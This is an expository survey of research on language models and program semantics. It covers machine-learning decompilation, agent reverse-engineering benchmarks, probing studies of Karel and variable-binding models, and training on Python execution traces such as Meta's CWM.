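Bytecode ought to be good training material, since it is compact and has an exact definition. Few researchers have tested this. Shimane and colleagues found 116 studies that use machine learning to decompile programs and counted which platform each one targets:

| Target | Studies |
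|---|---|
| Native machine code | 97 |
| Ethereum | 8 |
| WebAssembly, which runs in web browsers | 4 |
| Java virtual machine | 3 |
| Others, including Python bytecode | 4 |

No study in the count targets the bytecode of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The count covers only decompilation, but it indicates where the evidence is. General statements about what models learn from bytecode rest on a few specialised experiments. One of the Java studies, for example, trained a classifier only to resolve ambiguous jumps and left the rest of the decompilation to a conventional decompiler.

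Results from native code do not carry over automatically, because bytecodes differ in how much they preserve. A compiled Java program retains the names of its methods and the types of their inputs, which makes it much easier to decompile than native code. Ethereum programs, called smart contracts, are at the other extreme. Every value on the stack is a 256-bit number, and neither types nor function names survive. With x already on the stack, `x*2+1` becomes six bytes:

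```
60 02    put 2 on the stack
02       multiply
60 01    put 1 on the stack
01       add
```

In Ethereum bytecode, the byte `02` can be the number 2 or the instruction to multiply, and `01` can be the number 1 or the instruction to add. A preceding `60` shows that the byte is a number. A BPE tokenizer could join a multiply instruction to the `60` after it, producing a token that spans two instructions. Researchers can avoid this by training on a disassembled listing, which separates instructions from numbers, but then the model doesn't have to learn that separation itself. The problem is worse in x86-64 machine code, where instructions vary from 1 to 15 bytes in length.

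### What machine learning adds to decompilation

The survey also shows where decompilation research uses machine learning. Of the 394 studies that presented new methods, tools or tests, 277 did not use it. Conventional methods dominate the early steps, such as separating instructions from data and working out loops from jumps. Shimane and colleagues found only one study that uses machine learning to work out loops. By contrast, 31 of the 42 studies on recovering names use it.

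The division makes sense given what compilation loses. The binary keeps the jumps, so an algorithm can work out the loops, but the names are gone and no algorithm can compute them. From the bytes `8D 44 3F 01 C3`, a conventional decompiler might write `int sub_1000(int a1) { return 2*a1 + 1; }`. A language model trained on many functions could suggest a helpful name like `double_plus_one`, but it can't determine from the bytes that the programmer wrote `f`. Types fall in between because the binary keeps partial evidence about them. Of the 45 studies on recovering types, 16 use machine learning.

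The methods researchers use to check their results limit what these studies can show. In 89 of the 116 studies, they compared individual items, such as a name or a type, with the right answer. In 37, they measured how similar the recovered text was to the original. They ran the recovered program to see whether it behaved correctly in only 25, and checked a formal property such as equivalence in 6. Text similarity is an especially weak guide, because `x+x+1` and `x*2+1` are both perfect decompilations of the five bytes but only one will match the reference.

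### Reading whole programs

Current systems are far beyond this research. The best measurement is SRE-Bench, which Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. It tests reverse engineering, the process of working out what a program does from its binary. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs for the benchmark in C, C++, Rust and Go, because a model may recognise well-known software and remember its source code. The programs average about 17,000 lines and include games, network protocols, file compressors and device software. The researchers compiled them with different settings into 262 binaries and set six automatically scored tasks for each. For a file compressor, an agent has to work out the private format well enough to unpack archives exactly.

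Some models were tested under public conditions, with the companies' safeguards on and a limit on time and steps. Some were tested at the companies, with no safeguards or budget limit. A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks.

| Model | Public conditions: solved | Binaries with a gradable result, of 262 | No limits: solved in one attempt | No limits: solved within four |
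|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 181 | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 254 | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 223 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 256 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 262 | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 262 | not tested | not tested |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the same figures for Astra. It also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5 percent next to Astra's 88.0, but the two scores come from different conditions. The fair comparison is between their scores under public conditions, 12.5 and 82.3 percent. However, Astra often refused on safety grounds, and none of its runs on games or device software produced a gradable result, so its 82.3 percent covers only the other three kinds of program. Counting every binary, it solved 149 of 262,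 or 57 percent.

"Within four attempts" means that the graders judged at least one of the four correct. Someone analysing a real unknown program has no grader to identify the correct attempt. Astra succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 69 of the binaries, and the researchers did not test whether it could tell which attempts were correct.

The agents also had standard tools, including a conventional decompiler and a debugger, so the scores measure how well a model works with tools, not how well it reads raw bytes. Removing function and variable names from the binaries, which compilers can do, lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71 percent and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10 to 15 percent. It made no difference to Astra's score. Optimisation, which makes binaries much harder for people to read, barely affected the four strongest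 models. The weaker models seem to rely on names, as GPT-4 did with IR, while the strongest can largely do without them.

A further experiment with three compressors shows why the researchers wrote new programs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved a new compressor of about 1,100 lines under all eight compiler settings. They also solved every version of a publicly available compressor in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines, for two or three dollars each. On a large new compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at 10 to 30 times the cost. A test on public software of any size can therefore measure what a model remembers instead of how well it analyzes code, which is a problem for many earlier decompilation benchmarks.

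Outside research, people already use agents to decompile large commercial programs. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month project that aimed to recreate a popular first-person shooter accurately and completely by decompiling it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* names GoldenEye, Halo, Photoshop and bank mainframe software as other targets. These projects have an advantage over most programming work because the original binary still runs, so an agent can compile its reconstruction, compare the two and try again until they match.

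### Writing binaries directly

If models can read binaries this well, they may also be able to write them, and one popular prediction is that they will soon skip programming languages. Supporters argue that source code exists for people, and that a model that doesn't need it could produce faster or smaller programs than a compiler can. They also argue that training data would not be a problem, since compiling any program gives a matching pair of source code and binary.

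The measurements closest to writing a binary from a description are discouraging. A compiler translates GIMPLE or C into machine code almost without error. IRIS-14B, with specialised training, produced a wrong or invalid translation for 37 percent of the Codeforces programs, and it was only translating from one IR to another, which is a shorter step. LLM Compiler, after training on hundreds of billions of tokens of compiler output, reproduced the original assembly in 14 percent of cases. Both models are small, and larger ones would probably do better with the same training, but nobody has published a comparable test of the leading models.

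Small errors in binaries can also be hard to detect. If the fourth byte of `8D 44 3F 01 C3` becomes `02`, the function returns 2x+2 instead of 2x+1, but the program is still valid, so no parser or type checker will report an error. In source code, many mistakes produce an error message that shows a model what to fix. The chance of an error also grows with length. If each byte of a 100,000-byte program were right with a probability of 99.99 percent, independently of the others, the whole program would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. An agent that can run the program and repair it would do better, but repair is harder when nothing indicates where the mistake is.

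Compilers are very good at generating binaries, so a model can also produce one by writing source code, checking it and compiling it, much as the strongest agents used Python to generate Brainfuck.

The possible gain is hard to estimate. Cummins and colleagues' search saved 7.1 percent of file size just by putting the compiler's existing passes in a better order. Hand-written machine code could save more in a few heavily used routines, where a model could test its version against the compiler's. For whole programs, a simple experiment is missing. It would give the same model the same tasks, once with a compiler and once with only raw bytes, and compare how many programs work.

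## Can a model learn what programs mean from text alone?

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can learn what programs look like but not what they mean. LLM Compiler's translations of competition programs usually compiled but almost never behaved correctly.

### The argument that form is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. For a sentence, that is what the speaker wants to achieve. For a Java program, it is the function from inputs to outputs that one gets by compiling and running it. The meaning of the Java version of f is therefore the function that turns 3 into 7, 4 into 9, and so on.

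Bender and Koller then imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, with no bytecode, no compiler and no examples of inputs with their outputs. After any amount of training, the model fails when asked for the result of running a program. They admit that this test is unfair, and they use it to make the point that the training data contains no information about running programs. More data of the same kind would therefore not help.

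Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies so well that it can cut the cable and take the place of one of them. It handles small talk, but when the other person asks for help building a weapon against a bear, it can't give useful help because it has never connected words such as "rope" with any object.

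The Java on GitHub does not quite fit the thought experiment because it includes unit tests, short programs that check whether another program returns the expected result. For example, the test `assertEquals(7, f(3))` contains both an input to f, 3, and the expected output, 7. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They regard the tests as partial grounding, meaning a link between the text and something outside it.

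### What assertions can teach in principle

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the point about unit tests into a mathematical problem. Their learner has an assertion oracle instead of tests. The learner gives the oracle two expressions and a context, and the oracle answers whether the two mean the same thing there. After any finite number of queries, the learner writes down a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a second program, with no access to the oracle, can always tell from two representations whether the expressions are equivalent in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation because the representations only have to match whenever the meanings match, and need not be the meanings themselves.

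Emulation is always possible for a strongly transparent language, in which every expression means the same thing wherever it occurs. The proof is a short program:

1. Go through all possible strings in a fixed order.
2. Ask the oracle whether each one means the same as the target expression.
3. At the first yes, stop and return that string's position in the order.

In a language of plain arithmetic, `1+2` and `2+1` would both lead to `3`, if `3` is the first string in the order with that value. The two expressions get the same number, and any expression with a different value gets a different number.

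Python is not strongly transparent, since the `x` in f stands for 3 in one call and 5 in the next. Merrill and colleagues show that such a language can make emulation impossible, using programs of this form:

```python
def leq() -> bool:
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has an ordinary number in place of `n`. `M` is a hidden number, possibly infinite, that is the same in every program of the language. The learner can test whether `leq()` means the same as `True` for any `n` it chooses. If it tests 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and the answer is always yes, `M` could be infinite or it could be 1,000,001. Whenever the learner stops testing, a finite `M` just above the largest number it tried would have given the same answers as an infinite `M`, so the learner must be wrong about one of the two languages.

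The theorem sets a very strict standard, because the learner has to be right in every context. In this example, it fails only on numbers larger than any it has asked about. If there were a largest possible `n`, it could find `M` quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A model that understood f for every integer up to a trillion would also fail this standard, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can learn ordinary programs well.

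The positive theorem also leaves open whether ordinary training can teach a model meaning, because the theorem's learner goes through all possible strings, which no language model does. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They generated 819 million lines of logic such as `(T∧F)=(F∨F)`, in which both sides have the same truth value, and trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next token. No line equated an expression with `T` or `F` alone. A probe then used only the model's hidden states to predict whether two unseen expressions had the same value. It was right 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent on an untrained model.

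The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9 percent in a version of the language where other parts of an expression could reverse the meaning of a `T`. Changing the training text had a larger effect. Without lines that equate an expression with itself, the probe did no better than chance on the original language. The same simple probe also performed at chance on a separate model trained to fill in masked symbols. Text that contains assertions can therefore be enough for a model to learn meaning, but whether it does depends on details unrelated to the logic.

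### A robot that the model never sees moving

Logical expressions have a value but don't run in steps. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) tested whether a model learns how programs run. They used Karel, a teaching language from Stanford in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Their grids have 8 by 8 squares, some with obstacles or markers. They left out Karel's loops and conditions and kept five operations: `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker`, `pickMarker` and `move`, which takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way.

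They made each of their 500,000 training examples as follows:

1. Draw a random program of 6 to 10 operations.
2. Draw five random grids, run the program on each, and keep the grids from before and after.
3. Write out all ten grids as text, with one token per square, and put the program after them.

The training text includes the grids from before and after each program runs, but none from the middle of a run. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token of this text, making about six passes through the data. They tested it on 10,000 new tasks, giving it five pairs of before-and-after grids for each and having it write the program, with software that allowed only well-formed programs. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of the model's programs produced the correct final grid from all five starting grids.

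Progress was uneven, and Jin and Rinard divide the training into three phases:

| Phase | Part of training | Programs the model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | first half | very repetitive (at one point, nine `pickMarker` operations for every task) | about 10% |
| Syntax | 50 to 75% | far more varied | from 10% to 25% |
| Semantics | last quarter | about as varied as before | from 25% to over 90% |

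"Syntax" means less here than it does for Python, because any sequence of the five operations is a legal program and the software prevented the model from writing anything else. In the middle phase, the model was therefore learning to write programs as varied as those in its training data, not learning a grammar. In the last phase, it learned to fit its programs to the grids. It did not simply imitate the training programs, since its own became shorter than those on average while more and more of them were correct.

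### Reading the robot's position from the hidden states

A model could write correct programs without keeping track of the robot, so Jin and Rinard tested whether the model tracked it. They saved the model's hidden states as it wrote each operation, averaged them over the layers into 1,024 numbers, and ran the unfinished program to see where the robot was. They then trained a linear probe and small neural network probes with one or two hidden layers to predict, from those numbers, the robot's position relative to its starting square, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracy on these three features.

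They also trained probes to predict where the robot would be one and two operations later. For comparison, they calculated how often the robot's true current state would be the correct prediction.

| Predictor | Current state | One operation later | Two operations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer probe | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer probe | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
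| True current state, assumed not to change | 100.0% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The bottom row shows that the state changes slowly. Putting down or picking up a marker, for instance, changes none of the three features, so high scores are easier to get than they look. Every probe did worse than the comparison one operation ahead, and only the two-layer probe beat it two operations ahead, by 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model encodes something about what it intends to write. Their better evidence is that the comparison lost 24 points over two operations while the two-layer probe lost only 5, which would be surprising if the probe were just reading the current state and guessing.

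The "current" state is partly a prediction, because it is the state after the operation the model is about to write. The final grids help the model predict it, since they show what the program has to achieve. In another experiment, Jin and Rinard blanked out the final grids and fed the model ready-made programs. The two-layer probe's score on the current state fell to 63.8 percent. It scored 82.5 percent on the state one operation earlier, which follows entirely from what the model has already read. The hidden states therefore carry information about what a program has done so far, even without the final grids.

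Recall of the training data does not explain these results. Every training program had at least six operations, so the model had never seen a grid produced by only one to five operations. Even so, the two-layer probe read the robot's direction correctly 87 to 89 percent of the time after one to five operations, and 88 percent after six. Its accuracy on position fell steadily from 93 percent after one operation to 74 percent after six, as one would expect if small errors add up. There were some signs of recall, as the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5 to 59.9 percent between five operations and six, the shortest program length in the training data.

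### Changing the rules but not the text

These probes, like any others, might compute the program states themselves instead of reading them from the model. The hidden states could hold only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe could learn to execute those operations. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Hewitt and Liang's control with shuffled labels can't rule it out, because random labels follow no rules and a probe that had learned to execute programs would fail on them too.

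To solve this, they kept the programs and the hidden states but changed what the operations mean. They ran the programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict, from those hidden states, where the robot would go. If the hidden states hold only a list of operations, a probe should learn one set of rules about as easily as another. If they hold the robot's state under the original rules, the new probes have to convert that state into a different one and should do worse.

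One set of new rules swaps left and right. The other changes all five operations: `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. Here is where each set of rules takes a robot that starts out facing east with no obstacles nearby:

| Operation | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | at the start, facing south | at the start, facing north | 1 square east, facing east |
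| `move` | 1 square south, facing south | 1 square north, facing north | 1 square east, facing north |
| `move` | 2 squares south, facing south | 2 squares north, facing north | 1 square east, facing west |

The scores for the current state were lower under both sets of new rules with every probe:

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
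| One-layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Swapping left and right lowered the probes' scores only slightly because the robot's new path is a mirror image of the old one unless an obstacle gets in the way. A more powerful probe can do the mirroring itself, which would explain why the drop shrank from 5.9 points for the linear probe to 1.7 for the two-layer one. Changing all five operations makes the conversion much harder, and the scores fell further. Jin and Rinard took this as refuting the syntactic record hypothesis.

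### A stricter version of the control

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, later found two faults in this control. First, the model had written the programs with the final grids in its input, and those grids came from the original rules. Its hidden states could therefore have favoured those rules even if the model had not learned them. Second, changing all five operations may make the task harder. The two marker operations never affect the robot's position or direction under the original rules, but they turn it under the new ones. This gives the probe more to track, which alone could lower its score.

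Their new version used random programs that the model had not written, and replaced the final grid with a copy of the starting one. To make the new rules no harder than the original ones, they rotated the meanings of three operations, so that `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves forward and `move` turns right.

What they wanted to know was how much of a probe's accuracy is due to what the model learned from text that follows the original rules. Measuring this directly would require training a second model on text that follows the new rules. They showed that a lower limit is available without one. Write acc(A, B) for a probe's accuracy when the model trained on rules A and the probe predicts states under rules B:

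```
effect of training = acc(original, original) − acc(new, original)
                   ≥ acc(original, original) − acc(original, new)
```

The second line needs only the existing model, and it follows if acc(original, new) is at least as large as acc(new, original). Jin and Rinard argue that this condition holds because the two sets of rules are symmetrical. The symmetry is exact for a swap of two operations but not for a rotation of three, since undoing the rotation takes a different one. Swapping only `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly identical results.

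The model had seen states after 6 to 10 operations as final grids in training, but no states after fewer or more. The table gives approximate scores for probes trained and tested on each group, with the one-layer probe first and the two-layer probe second:

| States | Accuracy under the original rules | Lower limit on the effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 operations | 48% and 51% | 12 and 15 points |
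| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 operations | 52% and 58% | 4 and 7 points |

Training had a measurable effect in both cases, but the effect was smaller where the probe's accuracy was higher. A probe's raw accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned.

When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, however, the difference was around zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the mirror images, and point out that one valid set of rules with a positive result is enough. But the same swap had lowered every probe's score by a few points in their first study. That gap also nearly vanished when the final grids were blank, with the two-layer probe scoring 82.5 percent under the original rules and 82.4 with left and right swapped. In both cases the hidden states no longer had access to the final grids, so the earlier gap probably came from the grids and not from what the model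 had learned about turning. The evidence that the hidden states follow Karel's rules comes from the more drastic changes.

### Whether this counts as text alone

Bender and Koller's Java model is trained without inputs or outputs, while the Karel model is trained on five input-output pairs with every program. The Karel result is therefore not a counterexample to their main claim, and it even supports that claim. Because the programs are random, nothing in the text without the grids would distinguish `turnLeft` from `turnRight`, or either of them from `putMarker`, so everything the model learned about what the operations do came from the grids.

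The experiment does count against their reply about unit tests. Nobody equipped the Karel model to recognise the grids as inputs and outputs or told it that the program connects them. It learned to use them because doing so helped it predict the program. The Karel results show that a model can acquire information about execution while learning to predict the next token. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternatives to standard code models, repeats the criticism that next-token prediction models correlations between tokens and not what happens when code runs. That criticism fairly describes the training task, but not everything a model can learn from it.

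Programs are also an easier case than English. Text can contain everything a Karel program acts on, because the grid can be written out before and after the program runs, whereas text can only describe a coconut. A test for f likewise contains the actual values 3 and 7. Developers train real models on public code that includes tests, documentation examples and tutorials that print results, so these models have partial grounding in Bender and Koller's terms. Hardly any developer would deliberately create the case they describe. A fair test of it would need a large body of Java without tests, comments or printed results, and probably without meaningful names.

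A more serious objection to the Karel study is that its language is very simple. It has no loops or branches, so each operation runs once, in the order written, and the model has to follow at most ten steps. In a program with a loop, one line of text can produce thousands of states. The study's version of Karel also has no variables, so `move` stands for the same operation in every program. This puts the language on the easier side of the distinction Merrill and colleagues drew. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives a less favourable view of much larger models with richer languages. Some developers now put intermediate states into the training text instead of leaving the model to infer execution, as Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) did in *CWM*.

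The remaining objection is that the model may not use the robot's position, even though a probe can read it from the hidden states. In the second half of training, the accuracy of the probes rose together with the share of correct programs, and the correlation was strong (R² between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the probe). But many things improve together during training. The word "causal" in *Latent Causal Probing* refers to the effect of the training data on the hidden states, not the effect of the hidden states on the output. Jin and Rinard mention a study by Li and colleagues of a model trained on records of Othello games. In that study, the researchers edited the board position in the hidden states, and the model's next moves fitted the edited board. Jin and Rinard did not try the equivalent with the robot.

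### Following a variable from line to line

Researchers have made that kind of edit for variables, which Karel lacks and which are the obstacle in Merrill and colleagues' negative theorem. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 random programs. Each has 16 lines that assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and a last line that asks for the value of one of them. Here is a shorter example:

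```
a = 4
k = 7
b = a
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The answer is 7. To get it, the model has to take three steps, from `w` to `j` to `k` to 7, and ignore `a` and `b`. The longest chains in the data take four steps.

Accuracy again rose in jumps. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12 percent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent because the model had learned to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This gives 4 in the example, which is wrong, but it often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Accuracy stayed at that level for thousands of steps, then rose to 99 percent and eventually above 99.9 percent on new programs, whatever the length of the chain.

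To see how the finished model does it, the researchers ran each program twice, changing the digit at the start of the chain for the second run. They then copied one hidden state from the second run into the first. If the model's answer switched to the new digit, that hidden state was carrying the value at that point. The digit moves from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9, and attention heads in layer 11 then bring it to the end of the program. For the longest chains, the researchers could not trace it past the second assignment.

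The model also still uses the shortcut it relied on before it learned to follow chains. When the answer is on the first line, the earliest layers usually move the digit straight to the end of the program. The slower mechanism takes over only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The model would therefore get nearly full marks on a test in which the answer is usually on the first line, whether or not it could follow a variable.

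The final experiment changed even less of the hidden state. Wu, Geiger and Millière looked for directions in it that identify the digit on a line and others that identify the variable. Out of 512 possible dimensions, they picked 10 for digits and 26 for names, matching the number of digits and letters in the programs. Swapping only the digit directions between two runs changed the answer as predicted in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 percent. This is evidence that the model uses the information in these directions, and similar evidence is missing for Karel. Their probes also suggested that the model tracks only the parts of the program state it needs for the answer.

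These results are compatible with the negative theorem, because the programs use only 26 names, 10 digits and chains of at most four steps, while the theorem depends on a hidden number with infinitely many possible values. The programs also only copy digits from one variable to another, without calculating anything, so even perfect accuracy on them would not show that a model could run f.

Models trained on ordinary text show signs of similar mechanisms. Wu, Geiger and Millière describe a study by Davies and colleagues that traced how LLaMA-13B retrieves variable values, across several arithmetic tasks, to nine attention heads and one feed-forward block. Feng and Steinhardt found that sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models attach matching vectors to a thing and its attribute to mark that they belong together. The vectors still worked when the researchers transplanted them from one task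 to another.

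## Training on records of program execution

The Karel model's training data included the grids before and after each program but not those in between, and the variable-tracking model's data included only programs and final digits. Both models had to infer the intermediate states. An execution trace adds these states to the training text. Python traces are easy to produce because the interpreter can report the values of all local variables each time it reaches a new line.

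### A trace worked by hand

This function adds up `x*2+1` for every x below n:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for x in range(n):
        s += x*2+1
    return s
```

Code World Model (CWM), the 32-billion-parameter model that Copet and colleagues at Meta released in September 2025, learned from traces that alternate between observations and actions. An observation lists the local variables, and an action is the line that runs next. An ellipsis replaces any value that has not changed since the last observation. For `total(2)`, the trace looks like this:

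| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| n = 2 | `def total(n):` |
| n = … | `s = 0` |
| n = …, s = 0 | `for x in range(n):` |
| n = …, s = …, x = 0 | `s += x*2+1` |
| n = …, s = 1, x = … | `for x in range(n):` |
| n = …, s = …, x = 1 | `s += x*2+1` |
| n = …, s = 4, x = … | `for x in range(n):` |
| n = …, s = …, x = … | `return s` |
| returns 4 | |

The model receives the source code and the starting point and learns to predict everything else in order, with the same next-token loss as for other text. To predict `s = 4`, it has to find that x and s are both 1, compute 3 and add it. To predict `return s`, it has to determine that the loop has no numbers left.

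### How Meta trained Code World Model

Copet and colleagues collected Python functions from online sources. They generated inputs with Llama 3 70B and with fuzzing, which produces semi-random values, and recorded traces of more than 120 million functions. Two smaller sources supplied harder programs: correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems, and the test suites of more than 21,000 software repositories. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files.

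They also had another model, Qwen3-32B, retell traces in English and discarded every retelling that reached the wrong result, which left about 75 million. A retelling can skip uninteresting iterations of a loop or include the purpose of a step, and it resembles the reasoning that language models already write.

Most of this material entered at a stage called mid-training, between general pretraining and fine-tuning:

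| Stage | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion | mostly English sources, about 30% code |
| Mid-training | 5 trillion | 30% traces and agent records, 40% other code, 30% a repeat of the pretraining mix |
| Fine-tuning | 100 billion | instructions and worked reasoning, plus a repeat of earlier data |
| Reinforcement learning | | competition programming, software repair and mathematics |

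The agent records are 3 million logs of a language model trying to repair software, including the computer's responses. Copet and colleagues wanted both kinds of data to shape the model before it learned to follow instructions. They had to repeat some of the pretraining data to keep the model's scores on standard tests from dropping.

### What the traces added

CWM differs from other models in many ways, so its scores can't isolate the effect of the traces. Copet and colleagues therefore trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on 7 trillion tokens and varied only the last trillion. They tested these models on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions for which a model must either predict the output or find an input that produces a given output. They also tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in existing software that a model has to fix.

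| Added in mid-training | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Records of GitHub code changes | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Execution traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by 6, but did not improve software repair, where the gains came from the code changes and the agent records. The data sets were added in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what traces would do without the code changes.

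The full CWM's best-known result is predicting 94.3 percent of CRUXEval outputs correctly, which it did by reasoning in ordinary language with an average of 1,164 tokens per answer. When it wrote out the trace in the strict format, it scored 87.7 percent with 497 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, it scored higher with traces (87.3 percent) than with reasoning (83.3 percent). Reinforcement learning on competition problems, repairs and mathematics thus raised the reasoning score by 11 points and left trace prediction almost unchanged, so the 94.3 percent reflects several kinds of training. CRUXEval also keeps Python's usual rules, so it can't test how a model handles symbols with changed meanings.

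### Lines, instructions and scratchpads

A trace can take many forms. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, compared several of them by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on traces of about 300,000 functions, with an average of six inputs each. The model learned one of these ways of arriving at a function's output:

- **Output only.** The model gives the answer directly.
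- **Full scratchpad.** It writes all the local variables after every line.
- **Compact scratchpad.** It writes only the variables that changed, much like CWM's format.
- **Dynamic scratchpad.** It sees the code and the current state, and replaces that state with the next one. It never sees the earlier states.

The researchers trained Llama with dynamic scratchpads that track execution either line by line or one bytecode instruction at a time. In the bytecode version, the state includes the interpreter's stack. Training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting the next stack from 5.8 to 98.8 percent.

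The next table gives the share of correct outputs on CRUXEval and on functions with nested loops from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks.

| Format | CRUXEval | Nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| Dynamic, by line | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| Dynamic, by instruction | 73.5% | 78.5% |

Every kind of trace does much better than direct prediction. The differences among the better formats are less certain, because the second set has slightly fewer than 100 functions, so each function changes the score by about one percentage point.

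Smaller steps are easier to predict correctly, but each program has more of them. The line model predicted 96.3 percent of individual states perfectly and had to predict an average of 8.3 lines per CRUXEval function. If its errors were independent, it would get 73 percent of functions right, which matches its actual score. The instruction model predicted 98.8 percent of states correctly but had to predict 38.8 per function, which would give 63 percent if its errors were independent. It scored ten points higher, so its errors probably cluster in a few difficult programs.

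Tracing each bytecode instruction helps when a line of code performs several operations. For example, `s += x*2+1` becomes one multiplication and two additions, each with its own intermediate result. It doesn't help with a call like `text.find(",")`, which runs a routine written in C, because a Python trace shows only what the routine returns. Most of the models' CRUXEval errors involved string indexing or basic string operations, so finer steps made little difference on that benchmark.

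Dynamic scratchpads helped on long runs. One test function counts the steps a number takes to reach 1 if even numbers are halved and each odd n is replaced with 3n+1. On nine inputs of up to 3,038, the output-only model and the full scratchpad each got four right, the compact scratchpad got five, and the line-by-line dynamic scratchpad got eight. On a binary counter, one correct answer required the model to predict 14,055 states in a row without error. A model with a dynamic scratchpad doesn't have to reread an ever longer history, but the state must contain anything it needs from that history. In a loop over `('a', 'b', 'a')`, the value `'a'` doesn't show whether the loop is in its first or third round, so the researchers added a counter.

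### Where simulated execution goes wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines CWM's errors on CRUXEval and on HumanEval programs, for which the model had to predict outputs instead of writing code. CWM got 85.0 percent right on CRUXEval and 91.4 percent on HumanEval, and its failures had three main causes.

The first problem is that traces can be long. The trace of `total(n)` has 2n+4 actions, so the trace of `total(1000)` has 2,004. Rahmani allowed 8,000 tokens per trace, and 4.1 percent of the HumanEval runs did not finish. These runs made up almost half of the failures on that set.

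One remedy is to let the model skip steps. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Beck, Gehring and colleagues trained models on recorded runs in which each state follows a debugger command, such as stepping into a function, stepping over it, or running until a chosen line. When asked to run `total(1000)` until `return s`, such a model predicts the final state in one step. It can also predict inputs that might have led to a given state. For `f`, the only integer input that gives an output of 7 is 3, but many lists produce the same sorted list, so when reversing a sort the model has to choose a plausible input.

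The 32-billion-parameter version predicted the next state correctly more than 90 percent of the time for the main commands. It scored 83.2 percent on CRUXEval outputs and 66.5 percent on inputs. CWM scored 87.7 percent with full traces, so the method's advantage is control rather than accuracy. Skipping steps can also lower accuracy. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues let a line model jump up to ten lines at a time, it needed only 2.9 steps per function, but its accuracy fell from 73.3 to 60.8 percent.

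The second cause of error is strings, which made up 46 percent of CRUXEval's outputs but 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rahmani tested CWM on simple functions nested inside one another, without loops or branches. With five functions nested, CWM correctly answered all 70 programs on numbers, lists, sets and other non-string data. On strings, it got 75 percent right with two functions and 25 percent with five. It got 95.3 percent right when given the same string functions one at a time. If errors were independent, that rate would give 79 percent for five nested functions.

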